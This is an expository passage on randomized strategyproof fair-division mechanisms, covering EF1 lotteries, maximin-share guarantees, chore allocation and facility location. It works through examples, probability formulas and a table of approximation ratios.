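Such a lottery is easy to construct. Suppose person 1 ranks the goods a, b, c, d and person 2 ranks them a, c, b, d. We group each ranking into pairs from the top, then divide the goods into two bundles so that every pair is split. Person 1's pairs are {a, b} and {c, d}, and person 2's are {a, c} and {b, d}, so the bundles must be {a, d} and {b, c}. A coin toss decides who gets which bundle. This works for any two rankings, and both people find either outcome EF1.

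With three people, equal chances are not always compatible with EF1. Bu and Tao designed probabilities that depend on the reports, so that any envy disappears once one good is added to the envious person's bundle and one is removed from the other's. They also found that if each good can have any of three values, no strategyproof scheme for two people can always produce Pareto-optimal outcomes and limit envy to any fixed number of goods. With only two possible values, a strategyproof scheme can achieve both EF1 and Pareto optimality.

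Another measure of fairness after the draw is the maximin share. To find it, a person divides the goods into as many bundles as there are people, making the worst bundle as valuable to them as possible. The value of that bundle is their share. Under a deterministic strategyproof rule for two people, the guaranteed fraction of this share shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) found a strategyproof lottery that is envy-free before the draw and gives everyone at least 1/6 of their share in every outcome, for any number of people and goods.

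Each of the n people first nominates their n − 1 favourite goods. The probability that a person gets a good is

1/n + (1/n if they nominate it) − (number of other people who nominate it)/(n(n − 1)).

With three people, someone who is alone in nominating a good gets it with probability 2/3, and the other two get it with probability 1/6 each. A person's report affects only the middle term, which adds 1/n to their chance of getting each good they nominate, so they do best by nominating the goods they value most.

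The organizers then use the reported values to choose a lottery that distributes the high-value goods first and gives other goods to people who miss out, as compensation. Rankings alone would not be enough, because no method based on them can guarantee everyone more than 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) of their share, and this fraction shrinks as the number of people, n, grows.

These schemes protect only against lies that raise expected value. Someone who is especially afraid of a bad draw might still lie to influence which lottery the organizers choose.

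### Chores and mixed items

Sun and Chen show that even with two people and four chores, no deterministic rule for dividing the chores is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and equitable up to one chore. A division is equitable up to one chore if each person's cost, leaving out one of their chores, is no higher than anyone else's total cost.

Suppose both people report a disutility of 1 for each of four chores. The rule must give each of them two chores, so let person 1 get the first two. Now suppose person 1 does not mind those two. If person 1 says so, efficiency still requires the rule to give them both of those chores, and equity requires it to add one of the other two. By claiming to mind all four, person 1 gets only the two they don't mind.

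Sun and Chen's randomized scheme works when each chore has a publicly known cost and each person either bears that cost or does not mind the chore at all. If anyone does not mind a chore, the organizers give it to one of those people at random. People then take turns, in a random order, receiving the remaining chores. Each person gets each remaining chore with probability 1/n, so falsely claiming to mind a chore does not reduce their expected cost. In the example, person 1 expects a cost of 1 whether they are honest or not.

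The scheme even prevents groups from gaining by lying together. It is efficient and envy-free before the draw, and efficient and envy-free up to one chore after it. If a chore can have two different nonzero costs, no method can always achieve efficiency, envy-freeness up to one chore and equity up to one chore together, even if everyone is honest.

Sun and Chen designed a similar scheme for two people who may disagree about whether an item is good or bad. The organizers know how much each item is worth to someone who likes it and how bad it is for someone who dislikes it. If one person values an item more, they get it. The two divide the other items by chance and by taking turns. The scheme is strategyproof in expectation. Its allocation is envy-free and efficient before the draw, and EF1 and efficient after it.

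### One location for everyone

A single outcome can be fair after the draw if a compromise is available. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a street two kilometres long and must choose a site for a shared facility. If they toss a coin to choose one of their homes, each travels one kilometre on average, but one of them must travel two. If they choose a site in the middle, both travel one kilometre for certain.

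Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, compare two ways of measuring this. The worst expected distance is the highest of any person's expected distance. The expected worst distance is the distance travelled by whoever is farthest from the drawn outcome, averaged over draws. In the example, the coin toss has a worst expected distance of one kilometre and an expected worst distance of two.

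On a line, choosing the leftmost or rightmost reported location with equal probability is strategyproof. Everyone's expected distance from the chosen point is half the distance between these two locations, so the largest expected distance is as low as possible. It is harder to reduce the expected distance between the drawn point and whoever turns out to be farthest from it. Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the best strategyproof scheme guarantees only 1.5 times the minimum for this measure.

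The table shows the best ratio to the minimum that a strategyproof scheme can guarantee:

| | Worst expected distance | Expected worst distance |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| In a plane | between 1.09 and 1.598 | between 1.605 and 2 |
| In many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

Always choosing the same person's location already guarantees a ratio of 2. Randomization therefore helps with both measures on a line. In a plane, it is known to help only with the worst expected distance, and in many dimensions it hardly helps with either.

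The expected worst distance is an average over draws, so a low value does not guarantee that every draw is fair. Even on a line, the 1.5 guarantee is possible only if voters can gain by lying in some draws, though not on average. If lying must not help a voter in any draw, no scheme can guarantee a ratio meaningfully below 2.
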